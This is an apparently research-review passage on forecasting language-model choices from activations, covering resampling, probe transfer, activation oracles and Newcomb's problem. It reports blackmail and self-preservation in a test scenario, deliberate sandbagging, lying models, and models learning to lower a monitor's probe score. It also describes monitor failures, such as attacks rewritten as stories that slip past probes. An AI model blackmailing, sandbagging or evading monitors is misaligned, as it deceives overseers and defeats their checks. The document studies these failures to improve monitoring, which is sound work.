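To study long reasoning, researchers often resample whole sentences instead of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to maths problems written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. For each sentence, they compared the final answers of 100 continuations that kept it with the final answers of continuations where the model wrote something with a different meaning in its place.

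Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answers more than calculations did. But when the researchers stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer, calculations had the largest effect. Both results make sense because a calculation gives the model a number it needs, but the plan before it may already have made that calculation almost certain. Forcing an answer, as Boppana and colleagues also did, shows what the model would answer at that point, so it can miss an outcome that is already very likely.

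Bogdan and colleagues used only ten problems, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. Whether the model solves such a problem must depend on something that happens after the prompt. The study shows where in the response this happens, but it doesn't measure how often it happens on ordinary questions.

Removing one sentence can also understate an idea's importance, because the model may write the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the text. In a test scenario where models resort to blackmail, statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed someone. Removing plans had a larger effect, so a monitor that checked only for stated motives would have missed sentences with more influence on the blackmail rate.

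Some outcomes become likely gradually, with no single sentence that settles them. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked 40 responses in which it followed the hint without mentioning it. They then gave the model the same questions without the hint, followed by the first part of each response, and let it continue. The more of the response they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The best available forecast would improve in the same way.

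Resampling takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for signs of a fork that are easier to compute. One is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured it for over a million tokens of reasoning by Qwen3-8B. About half the tokens had entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had entropy above 0.672. Entropy tended to be highest at words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose", and the researchers call these high-entropy tokens forks. Lowering the temperature only at these tokens hurt performance more than lowering it at the others.

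But high entropy shows only that the wording is uncertain. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities when both lead to the same answer. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tested this by sampling 16 continuations from each of many points in a response to estimate the chance of a correct answer at each point. Entropy located the turning points about as well as blindly choosing line breaks. Changes in the answer the model gave when interrupted located them better. In one response, six of the ten points chosen by entropy came after the outcome was settled.

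Averaging entropy over whole sentences may work better. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) found that high-entropy tokens cluster in small parts of a response, and that sentence averages gave the best branching points of the methods it compared. But those points were chosen to be useful for training, and they are not necessarily where the likely answer changes.

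### Different outputs at temperature zero

On many servers, a model's output isn't repeatable even with the temperature set to zero, though it should be. The cause begins with rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

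A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size affects how the software divides up long sums, and so how it rounds them. The resulting differences in the logits are tiny, but they can change the top token when two tokens are nearly tied. If that token is a fork, the final answer may change too.

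Differences between runs arise mainly because the server's load varies, and the batch size varies with it, according to the Thinking Machines Lab passages that Willison (2025) quotes. In 2025 the company rejected the explanation many engineers had given, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Users can't see or control how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so the differences look random to them even though each calculation is repeatable.

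Routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size can make greedy responses repeatable. Thinking Machines released such routines, and LMSYS built on them in SGLang, its software for running language models. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a vendor's page, reports that 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs with ordinary routines and matched every time with the new ones, which added about 34% overhead. Researchers who label each prompt with a single greedy response should use such routines or repeat the run, because otherwise some labels may depend on the server's traffic.

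### Before or after the fork

Whether a decision can be forecast from the prompt depends on how often the model repeats it across runs. If 30 runs all give the same answer, the chance of any other answer is probably below 10%. Most of the GPT-3.5 responses without an abrupt change were of this kind, with one outcome highly likely throughout.

Repeated runs would also help explain some of the earlier probe results. Cox and colleagues sampled their models' text at random, so their probes could forecast answers about anachronisms almost perfectly only if few of those questions got different answers on different runs. The probes scored lower on logical deduction, and repeated runs would show how much of that was due to random sampling rather than weak probes.

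When repeated runs disagree, a forecast made after they diverge can be more accurate, but it leaves less time to act. In three of the seven tasks that Bigelow and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, many of the abrupt changes in the likely outcome came near the end of the response. In one physics question, the outcome stayed uncertain until the model began to write its answer. The next token was "9" with a probability of 54% and "8" with a probability of 29%, and each digit began a different answer. Just before that token, even a perfect reading of the activations could have predicted it correctly only 54% of the time.

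## Do forecasts hold for choices unlike those the probe was trained on?

Random sampling limits forecast accuracy even on familiar prompts. A probe can also fail when the cases it is used on differ from those it was trained on, which researchers call distribution shift. This affects every monitor to some degree, because users write things its developers never collected.

### What can be new about a case

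Suppose researchers train a probe to forecast whether a model will refuse requests for help with hacking. Later cases can differ from the training data in at least five ways:

| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| The example | Another hacking request from the same collection |
| The wording | A hacking request disguised as a story |
| The task | Requests about poisons instead of hacking |
| The type of decision | Whether the model will call a tool |
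| The model | The same requests after further training of the model |

Many studies shuffle their data and set aside a random part for testing. This tests only whether a probe works on new examples of the same kind, because both parts share the same topics, phrasing and quirks. For instance, *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) used probes to predict which option a model would pick, often with more than 90% accuracy. But each benchmark had its own probe, so these results don't show whether a probe would work on a benchmark it wasn't trained on.

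### Forecasting success in new subjects

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes to forecast from a trivia question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They then tested the probes on five other sets of questions. For comparison, they trained a text classifier on the same trivia, using a separate model to summarise each question as a vector of 3,072 numbers. The table gives the range of AUROC across six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

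| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia questions | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On the next four sets, the probe beat the classifier in 23 of 24 comparisons. A researcher who used only a random split would therefore usually have chosen the method that transferred worse.

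The probes trained on trivia failed on GSM8K but worked well on simple sums, so the obstacle is more likely something about problems with several steps than arithmetic itself. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues instead suggest that models represent correctness in factual recall and in arithmetic along different directions. Probes trained on GSM8K did reasonably well on it, so the activations contained a usable signal that the trivia probes missed. Training on 48,540 trivia questions gave no better results than training on about 2,560, and the score on GSM8K stayed near chance at every size.

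These are real forecasts, but they predict whether the model will succeed rather than which of several things it will choose to do.

### Forecasting the same action on new topics

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which a probe uses the activations from part of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B to predict whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers trained the probes on chemistry questions, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and a mix of other reasoning tasks, and tested them on maths puzzles. Every kind of probe they tried had an AUROC above 0.90.

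Longer reasoning is more likely to be near its end, so the researchers balanced the two outcomes among test cases of similar length. GPT-5.2, which read the same partial reasoning as text, did worse than chance because it nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the paper version of this work, reports that human reviewers also often did no better than chance on its tasks.

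The test had only 58 cases and excluded those that would have been hardest to forecast. The researchers continued each partial response 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations had the same outcome. The result therefore shows that the probes can predict a nearly certain outcome on a new topic, but the test didn't measure how well they predict uncertain ones.

In another task, Gemma 3 27B could type a command to "delete itself" if it got frustrated, and the user kept telling it that its answers were wrong. Probes were trained to predict whether the next reply would contain the command. A linear probe trained on the same mix of non-mathematical topics did well on maths puzzles, and better than one trained on such puzzles.

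Forecasts of a third behaviour did not transfer. Ivanova and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B how confident it was in an answer it had just given. From the chain of thought behind that answer, the probes had to predict whether the model would report more or less confidence than it usually did on that question. The researchers scored them by

$$\text{share of positive cases caught} \times \text{share of negative cases left alone},$$

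which is 0.25 for random guessing between two equally common outcomes. Trained on ethical dilemmas, no method scored above 0.48 on new dilemmas. On maths puzzles, the probes fell almost to zero.

The training data may partly explain this, since it had 286 examples, all from ethical dilemmas. The forecast was also indirect, because Qwen no longer had access to its earlier reasoning when it rated its confidence. The reasoning could affect the rating only through the reply.

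All these tests change the topic but keep the decision the same. None of them uses, say, a probe for stopping to forecast self-deletion.

### Failures on inputs and on existing text

Much of the evidence on transfer comes from probes that classify a prompt or a finished statement rather than forecast a choice. But forecasting probes use the same activations and can fail for the same reasons.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven models to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On a random fifth of the same data, the probes were at least 98.8% accurate. But they flagged at most 30.5% of the prompts in HarmBench and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, two other sets of harmful requests. One probe for Gemma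 3 27B was 99.4% accurate on familiar data but flagged no HarmBench prompts.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8% to 37% of these prompts correctly. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently relied heavily on how the harmful prompts were phrased.

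The HarmBench and AdvBench figures depend on one fixed cut-off, and both sets contain only harmful prompts. The detectors failed at that cut-off, but we can't tell from these figures whether the probes could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

Deception probes read text that the model has already written. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests several that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. One probe uses the difference between the activations for "Yes" and "No" as answers to the question "Are you being deceptive?". Its designers chose the sign of the direction empirically, and it was the opposite of what one would expect. This probe's scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.96 depending on the condition, and those of a probe built from role-play examples ranged from 0.39 to 0.94. These swings suggest that the probes respond to something that accompanies lying in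 some settings but not others.

Lies are also hard to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney and Africa (2026) found that many models trained to lie for lie-detection experiments don't clearly do this, which makes detectors' earlier successes and failures hard to interpret. They built 13 models whose chains of thought revealed the hidden belief, and tested prompted lies in 31 open models. On the prompted lies, two kinds of activation probe and two other detectors all improved as models became more capable. They still conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

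A probe can fail when the model changes, even if the prompts stay the same. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), deception probes gave a strong signal on one model trained to underperform on purpose, but not on another. The preference probe that Gilg and colleagues had trained on Qwen stopped working once they trained the model to behave like a sadist. Training a model against a probe, for example by rewarding low scores, can also make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to lower its score without changing its behaviour.

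### Why a good probe stops working

Topic and format can mislead a probe because many different directions fit the same training data. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first, $d$, is 1 if the model will refuse and −1 if it will comply. The second, $c$, is 1 if the prompt is a question and −1 if it is an instruction. If the model refused all the questions in the training data and none of the instructions, then $c=d$ in every case. A probe with weights $(1-a,\,a)$ gives the score

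$$(1-a)\,d + a\,c = d,$$

so every value of $a$ works perfectly, both in training and on a random held-out part. Now suppose that the model refuses only instructions in a new dataset, so that $c=-d$. The score becomes $(1-2a)\,d$. The AUROC is still 1 if $a$ is below one half, but it is 0 if $a$ is above one half. Nothing in the original data could have shown which probe was better.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained each of their probe designs 100 times from different random starting points. They picked the version of each design with the lowest error on a validation set, but another version often did much better on the test data, so validation error did not reliably show which version would transfer best.

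A probe can also keep the right direction but need a new cut-off. Suppose positive cases score about 8 in training and negative cases about 4, so researchers set the cut-off at 6. If a new topic lowers all the scores by 3, positive cases score about 5 and negative ones about 1. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe misses every positive case because they all fall below the cut-off. Ivanova and colleagues found signs of this in the confidence task, where one probe had an AUROC of 0.6 despite a near-zero score at its fixed cut-off. Researchers can correct a cut-off with a few labelled cases from the new topic, but they need to retrain a probe that has the wrong direction.

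### A short signal in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues found that prompt length caused their probes' worst failures. The probes flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they classify the input and don't forecast Gemini's response. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Google has deployed probes based on this work.

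Averaging over tokens explains much of the problem. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 0.2, just above a cut-off of zero. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the same attack falls below the cut-off, with an average of about −0.99, because the other tokens outweigh it.

One remedy is to average over short stretches and take the highest result. If $s_j$ is the score at token $j$, a simple version for stretches of ten tokens is

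$$\max_t \; \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} s_j .$$

This gives 5 for the example at either length. Kramár and colleagues used a version that also learns how much weight to give each token. The table compares several designs.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
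| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Checking only the highest-scoring individual tokens catches every long attack, but it also raises false alarms because a long prompt contains many harmless tokens that could score highly. Averaging scores over ten tokens removes most of these false alarms and works almost as well as training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

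Better pooling did not solve the problem of new wording. The design with ten-token averages missed only 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks, but 42.5% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. It also missed 26.3% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten attacks and 13.5% of those that unfolded over several turns.

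Running a language model on every prompt is expensive, so the researchers used the probe alone when its score was very high or very low and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about the rest. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower overall error than using only the probe or only Flash, though the margins of error were wide.

### More variety, not just more data

Varied training data breaks some of the accidental correlations between a decision and its context. In the example with questions and instructions, even a few refused instructions would penalise a probe that relied on $c$. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the trivia probe, whose questions covered many subjects, transferred best overall. Probes trained on narrower sets often learned directions nearly perpendicular to each other, which suggests that they picked up cues specific to each set.

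Ivanova and colleagues predicted when reasoning would stop, using two training sets of the same size, one on mixed topics and one on maths. This let them separate the effect of variety in the training data from the effect of quantity. Probes that read sparse-autoencoder features and a classifier based on word counts both predicted the outcome on maths puzzles better after training on mixed topics, even though the maths set matched the subject of the puzzles.

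To measure transfer, researchers have to leave whole tasks out of training and choose the layer, cut-off and probe design without looking at those tasks. Otherwise, the test no longer uses unseen tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose their layers using trivia alone, and Kramár and colleagues drew their validation and test data from different sources. The number of tasks matters more than the number of examples. Testing a probe on 1,000 cases from each of seven new tasks gives only seven observations of how well it transfers, and Ivanova and colleagues give this warning about their own averages over seven tasks.

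### Asking questions about activations

An ordinary probe produces one score with one meaning, so nobody can ask a refusal probe which story a model will write. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. An activation oracle starts as a copy of the model it will study. Researchers save an activation vector $v$ from the original model and give the oracle a prompt with a placeholder token and a question, such as "Is this statement true?". After the oracle's second layer, they change the activation $h$ at the placeholder to

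$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

which adds the direction of $v$ at the same length as $h$. The oracle then answers in words.

The training data had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions the original model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest were requests for up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. With the total held at 400,000 examples, adding the token task to the other two improved most results, so variety helped here too.

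The oracles also worked on models that had been trained further, although they had not been trained on activations from such models. In one test, researchers had trained 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, the oracle had to recall facts about fictional people that researchers had trained into a model. It was right about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Both tests measured how well the oracle could extract information the model already had, rather than predict a choice the model had yet to make.

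An oracle can also succeed by text inversion, in which it reconstructs the nearby text from an activation and answers from that text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many apparent successes to this. It also finds that oracles often gave vague answers, and confident but made-up ones when pressed for detail. Probes that read the question have the same problem, but it is harder to spot in oracles because they answer in fluent sentences.

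Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make text inversion less useful. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split chains of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the words of the first. Training on these questions gave the largest single improvement on their new benchmark. The benchmark includes two forecasting tasks, in which the oracle predicts which option the model would choose if someone interrupted its reasoning on a multiple-choice question, and whether the model is about to change course.

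That is close to forecasting decisions with a general reader, but the type of forecast was not entirely new to the oracle, which had trained on many questions about how a chain of thought continues. Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles directly on the tasks from Ivanova and colleagues. These often matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. In one early run, a version that was given the text instead of the activations did about as well as the oracle, though the researchers don't consider that run strong evidence.

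Repeating a question helps identify unreliable answers. On the secret-word task, single answers from an oracle were right 46.6% of the time in this study. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but such agreement occurred in only 19.4% of cases.

### Words the model is disposed to say

Researchers at Anthropic described another general reader in 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens needs no labelled decisions. It measures how a small change to an activation would change what the model writes, now or later. For layer $\ell$, the researchers average this effect over positions in 1,000 prompts:

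$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later token. Multiplying a new activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's final matrix gives a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say. The logit lens skips the multiplication by $J_\ell$, so its output is hard to interpret in earlier layers, where the model represents things differently. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the activations made up of a few directions that each correspond to a word.

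When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. In a model disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". Nobody had trained the lens to detect malicious code, so words like these could be useful clues about an unfamiliar decision.

But the lens is designed to find words the model could say across many contexts, including words it never writes in this one, so a high-ranking word is only a clue to what the model will do. A high rank for "trick" might precede a harmful action, or the model might be considering whether the user is playing a trick. To tell how well the word predicts harmful actions, researchers would have to count how often it ranks high before one and how often it ranks high when none follows.

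The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. Anthropic says the J-space is not involved in most of what a model does, such as speaking fluently or recalling simple facts. A choice the model makes by routine might therefore not show up there.

The main results for both readers concern what a model knows, represents or has learned to hide, so they do not establish that either reader can reliably forecast a new type of decision. A direct test would use a decision absent from the oracle's training. Researchers would fix the oracle's question and the lens's words in advance, record the forecasts before the model responds, and compare them with those of a text-only reader. They could also train an ordinary probe on that decision to measure how much less accurate the general readers are.

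## Would such a reader count as the predictor in Newcomb's problem?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to one-box, and leaves the box empty otherwise. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is usually right.

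Nozick suggested imagining the predictor as a being from another planet. A probe that forecasts a language model's choice from its activations is a more ordinary candidate, but it needs more than accuracy to count as the predictor.

### When one-boxing pays

Evidential decision theory treats a choice as evidence. It recommends the act with the highest expected payoff, given that the agent performs it. Let $a$ be the chance of a "one box" prediction if the agent one-boxes, and $b$ the chance of the same prediction if the agent two-boxes. The expected payoffs in dollars are

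$$V(\text{one box}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,a, \qquad V(\text{both}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,b + 1{,}000.$$

One-boxing therefore pays more on average when $a - b > 0.001$. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis states the condition in this form. If the predictor has the same accuracy $R$ for both choices, then $a = R$ and $b = 1-R$, and the condition becomes $R > 0.5005$, which is barely better than chance. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would still take one.

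The figure of 0.5005 applies only if the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. Suppose a model one-boxes in 100 of 1,000 runs and two-boxes in the other 900. The table compares three readers.

| Runs in which the reader forecasts "one box" | Accuracy | $a$ | $b$ | Expected dollars from one box | Expected dollars from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 60 of the 100 one-box runs, 60 of the 900 others | 90.0% | 0.60 | 0.07 | 600,000 | 67,667 |
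| 5 of the 100 one-box runs, 36 of the 900 others | 86.9% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 50,000 | 41,000 |

The first reader is 90% accurate, but it always forecasts the more common choice, so the model's choice is no evidence about what is in the opaque box. The third reader is less accurate and barely better than guessing, yet it meets the condition. AUROC is therefore a better guide than accuracy to whether a reader meets the condition. If a probe's AUROC is 0.55, $a$ exceeds $b$ by at least 0.05 at some cut-off.

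### What the agent knows about the reader

The probabilities in the condition are the agent's own, and the agent may have information beyond the reader's track record. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle predicts correctly 99% of the time. The oracle asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She then learns nothing new from her choice, despite the oracle's accuracy.

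An agent's ignorance can have the opposite effect. Neal describes a predictor that makes the same prediction for everyone, which is whatever most people choose. Suppose an agent knows that 80% of people make the same choice, but doesn't know which one, and considers itself typical. It should think it 80% likely that most people one-box if it one-boxes itself, but only 20% likely if it two-boxes. The gap is 0.6, so an evidential theorist would one-box, even though the prediction uses no information about this agent in particular. The first reader in the table therefore fails the condition only for an agent that knows which choice is more common.

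A probe that detects only the wording of the question is in a similar position. Suppose there are two equally common wordings, and a model one-boxes 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. A probe that forecasts the usual response to each wording will be 90% accurate, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$. But it makes the same forecast every time a given wording appears. The wording is also part of the model's input, so if the model has accurate information about how it usually responds, its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast.

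A reader that tracks the model's computation faces a version of the same problem, because activations at the end of the prompt don't vary between runs. For an observer who knew the prompt and the model's exact probability of one-boxing, the choice would give no further evidence about the forecast. If the model has no access to that probability, its choice can still give it evidence about the forecast.

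Neal also points out that someone who randomises, one-boxing with probability 0.8, can infer that a good predictor expected one box. Nozick avoided this by having the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone who randomises, a rule that might exclude every model that samples its tokens. In a variant by Scott Aaronson, which Neal mentions, the predictor fills the box with the same probability $p$ that the agent has of one-boxing. This variant suits a probe that forecasts a probability. The expected payoff is $1{,}000{,}000\,p + 1{,}000\,(1-p)$, which is highest for an agent certain to one-box.

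### Two replies to the evidential theorist

Causal decision theory judges an act only by its effects. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking one. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, therefore recommends taking both however reliable the predictor is. Improving a probe from 60% to 99.9% accuracy would not change his recommendation.

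One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if two-boxing is rational. Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because the predictor had reserved it for people who would choose irrationally. He admits that this does not refute one-boxers, who can consistently reject his view of what is rational.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, recommend one-boxing for a different reason. On their theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, assuming that anything else computing the same procedure would give the same output. They compare this to two working calculators, which both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 although neither affects the other. If both calculators are also pink, that is mere correlation, since one would still be pink if the other were green. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a predictor with an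 accurate model of the agent's reasoning is like the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the link between the agent's choice and the prediction but doesn't remove it.

Newcomb's problem differs from one in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Smokers get cancer more often, but the cancer does not depend on what a smoker's reasoning concludes, so functional decision theory recommends smoking. A probe that detects only wording creates a similar situation. The wording influences both the forecast and the choice, but the forecast would stay the same if the model drew a different conclusion from the same words. Such a probe could be highly accurate and still give a functional decision theorist no reason to one-box.

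A probe that tracks the computation behind the choice is harder to classify. It reads a value partway through the model's own calculation rather than repeating the decision procedure separately. To apply the theory, one has to decide whether imagining a different choice means imagining a different value at that point, which would change the forecast, or the same value followed by different later steps, which would not. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of how to reason about a fixed procedure giving an output it doesn't actually give. They call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

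Changing the value the probe reads or retraining the model can help show whether the probe tracks the model's choice or only the question, but neither experiment provides the missing rule for imagining a different output.

### Before or after the model sees the problem

In the usual story, the predictor fills the boxes before the agent deliberates. Neal considers this essential, because earlier deliberation could influence the prediction. He rejects a proposal to build a predictor from brain signals that precede awareness of a decision by about 0.4 seconds, since this would leave the agent no time to think.

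A reading at the end of the prompt comes later than the prediction in this story. The model has already processed the whole problem, so some of the computation behind its choice may have influenced the forecast. But it hasn't written any reasoning yet, and nothing it writes later can change the activations at earlier tokens. Lewis requires only that the choice not affect the prediction, and he allows the prediction to come after the choice. By his standard, an end-of-prompt reading can serve as the prediction for a model that then reasons at length, as long as the choice is still open.

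A reading just before the answer is different, because the model's reasoning has helped to cause the forecast. If the model reasons its way to one-boxing before the reading, it helps to put the million in the box, so even a causal theorist has a reason to one-box at that stage. After the reading, a causal theorist would again take both boxes. A model that reasoned this way throughout would look like a one-boxer to the probe and then two-box, making the probe unreliable. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a causal decision theorist would gladly accept a binding commitment to one-box before the prediction. Training a model to one-box could have the same effect if the training came before the reading.

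A forecast made before the model is given the problem could use activations on that problem only if a researcher first ran a copy of the model on it. Otherwise, the forecast would have to rely on other evidence, such as the model's choices in other problems.

### Running a copy instead

Lewis calls simulation the best example of a predictive process. To predict what he will do, someone could make a replica of him, put it in the same situation and see what it does. He adds that even a poor replica may have some predictive power. Nobody can copy a person in this way, but Neal points out that it would be easy to duplicate an AI running on a digital computer. If the AI's surroundings were also artificial, someone could run the duplicate ahead of the original on a faster machine and predict the original's choice perfectly.

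For a language model, perfect prediction requires repeatable greedy decoding or the same random seed and software. Otherwise, a copy is only another sample. If the model one-boxes with probability $p$, one copy matches it with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

When $p = 0.9$, a single copy is right 82% of the time, whereas a probe that identified the model's more likely choice would be right 90% of the time. Taking the majority choice of three copies raises accuracy to about 88%, and adding more copies brings it closer to 90%. A major advantage of copies is that they need no training data, so they also work on kinds of choice that a probe wasn't trained on.

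The probe needs far less computation per forecast than a copy of the model does. For Gemma 2-2B-it, a linear probe multiplies 2,304 numbers by their weights, using an activation the model computes anyway. A copy needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about a trillion multiplications for two billion parameters and a 500-token response, plus the computation for processing the prompt. However, someone has to label the probe's training data. If this takes 500 complete responses, the probe saves computation only after about 500 forecasts. A copy also causes delay, because an operator who wants to stop a harmful action must wait for the copy to finish before letting the original act.

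A copy can also change the decision problem. Neal argues that an agent who knows the predictor uses a faithful simulation can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the original, one-boxing costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With equal chances of being either, the expected gain from one-boxing is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1{,}000{,}000) = 499{,}500 \text{ dollars}.$$

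Causal decision theory then recommends one-boxing too, provided the simulation cares how much the original receives. Neal makes this argument about people, and leaves open whether the right choice is the same for an AI and whether an AI and its exact duplicate would be two conscious beings or one.

A probe on the original model's activations does not create a second agent whose choice determines what goes in the box, so the disagreement between causal and evidential decision theory remains. In this respect, a probe is closer than a copy to the predictor Nozick described, even when the copy is more accurate.

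### No forecast from activations so far

No published study appears to have forecast a language model's choice in Newcomb's problem from its activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) comes close, since it lists a tendency to one-box among its behaviours. Braun built steering vectors for Llama 2-7B-Chat by appending each of the two possible answers to a question and recording the activations at the answer token. Because the answer was already in the text, these activations can't show whether a probe could have forecast it.

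*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) compares models' written answers to multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. It measures similarity by how often two models give the same answer, and models answering at random would agree about 34.1% of the time. One question is about what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, with the other prisoner as an imperfect replica. The agreement rate could therefore suggest how well one model would serve as a replica of another, although two models that agree on a questionnaire might still act differently when facing the boxes.

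A direct test could read activations partway through the model's reasoning, where they differ between runs of the same prompt. Researchers would then compare how often the probe forecast "one box" in runs that ended in one-boxing and in runs that ended in two-boxing. They would also need to compare the probe with a text-only reader, since the model may already have written which way it was leaning. With 200 runs of each kind, they could easily detect a difference between 60% and 40%. If the true difference were close to 0.001, they would need about two million runs of each kind just to distinguish it from zero.
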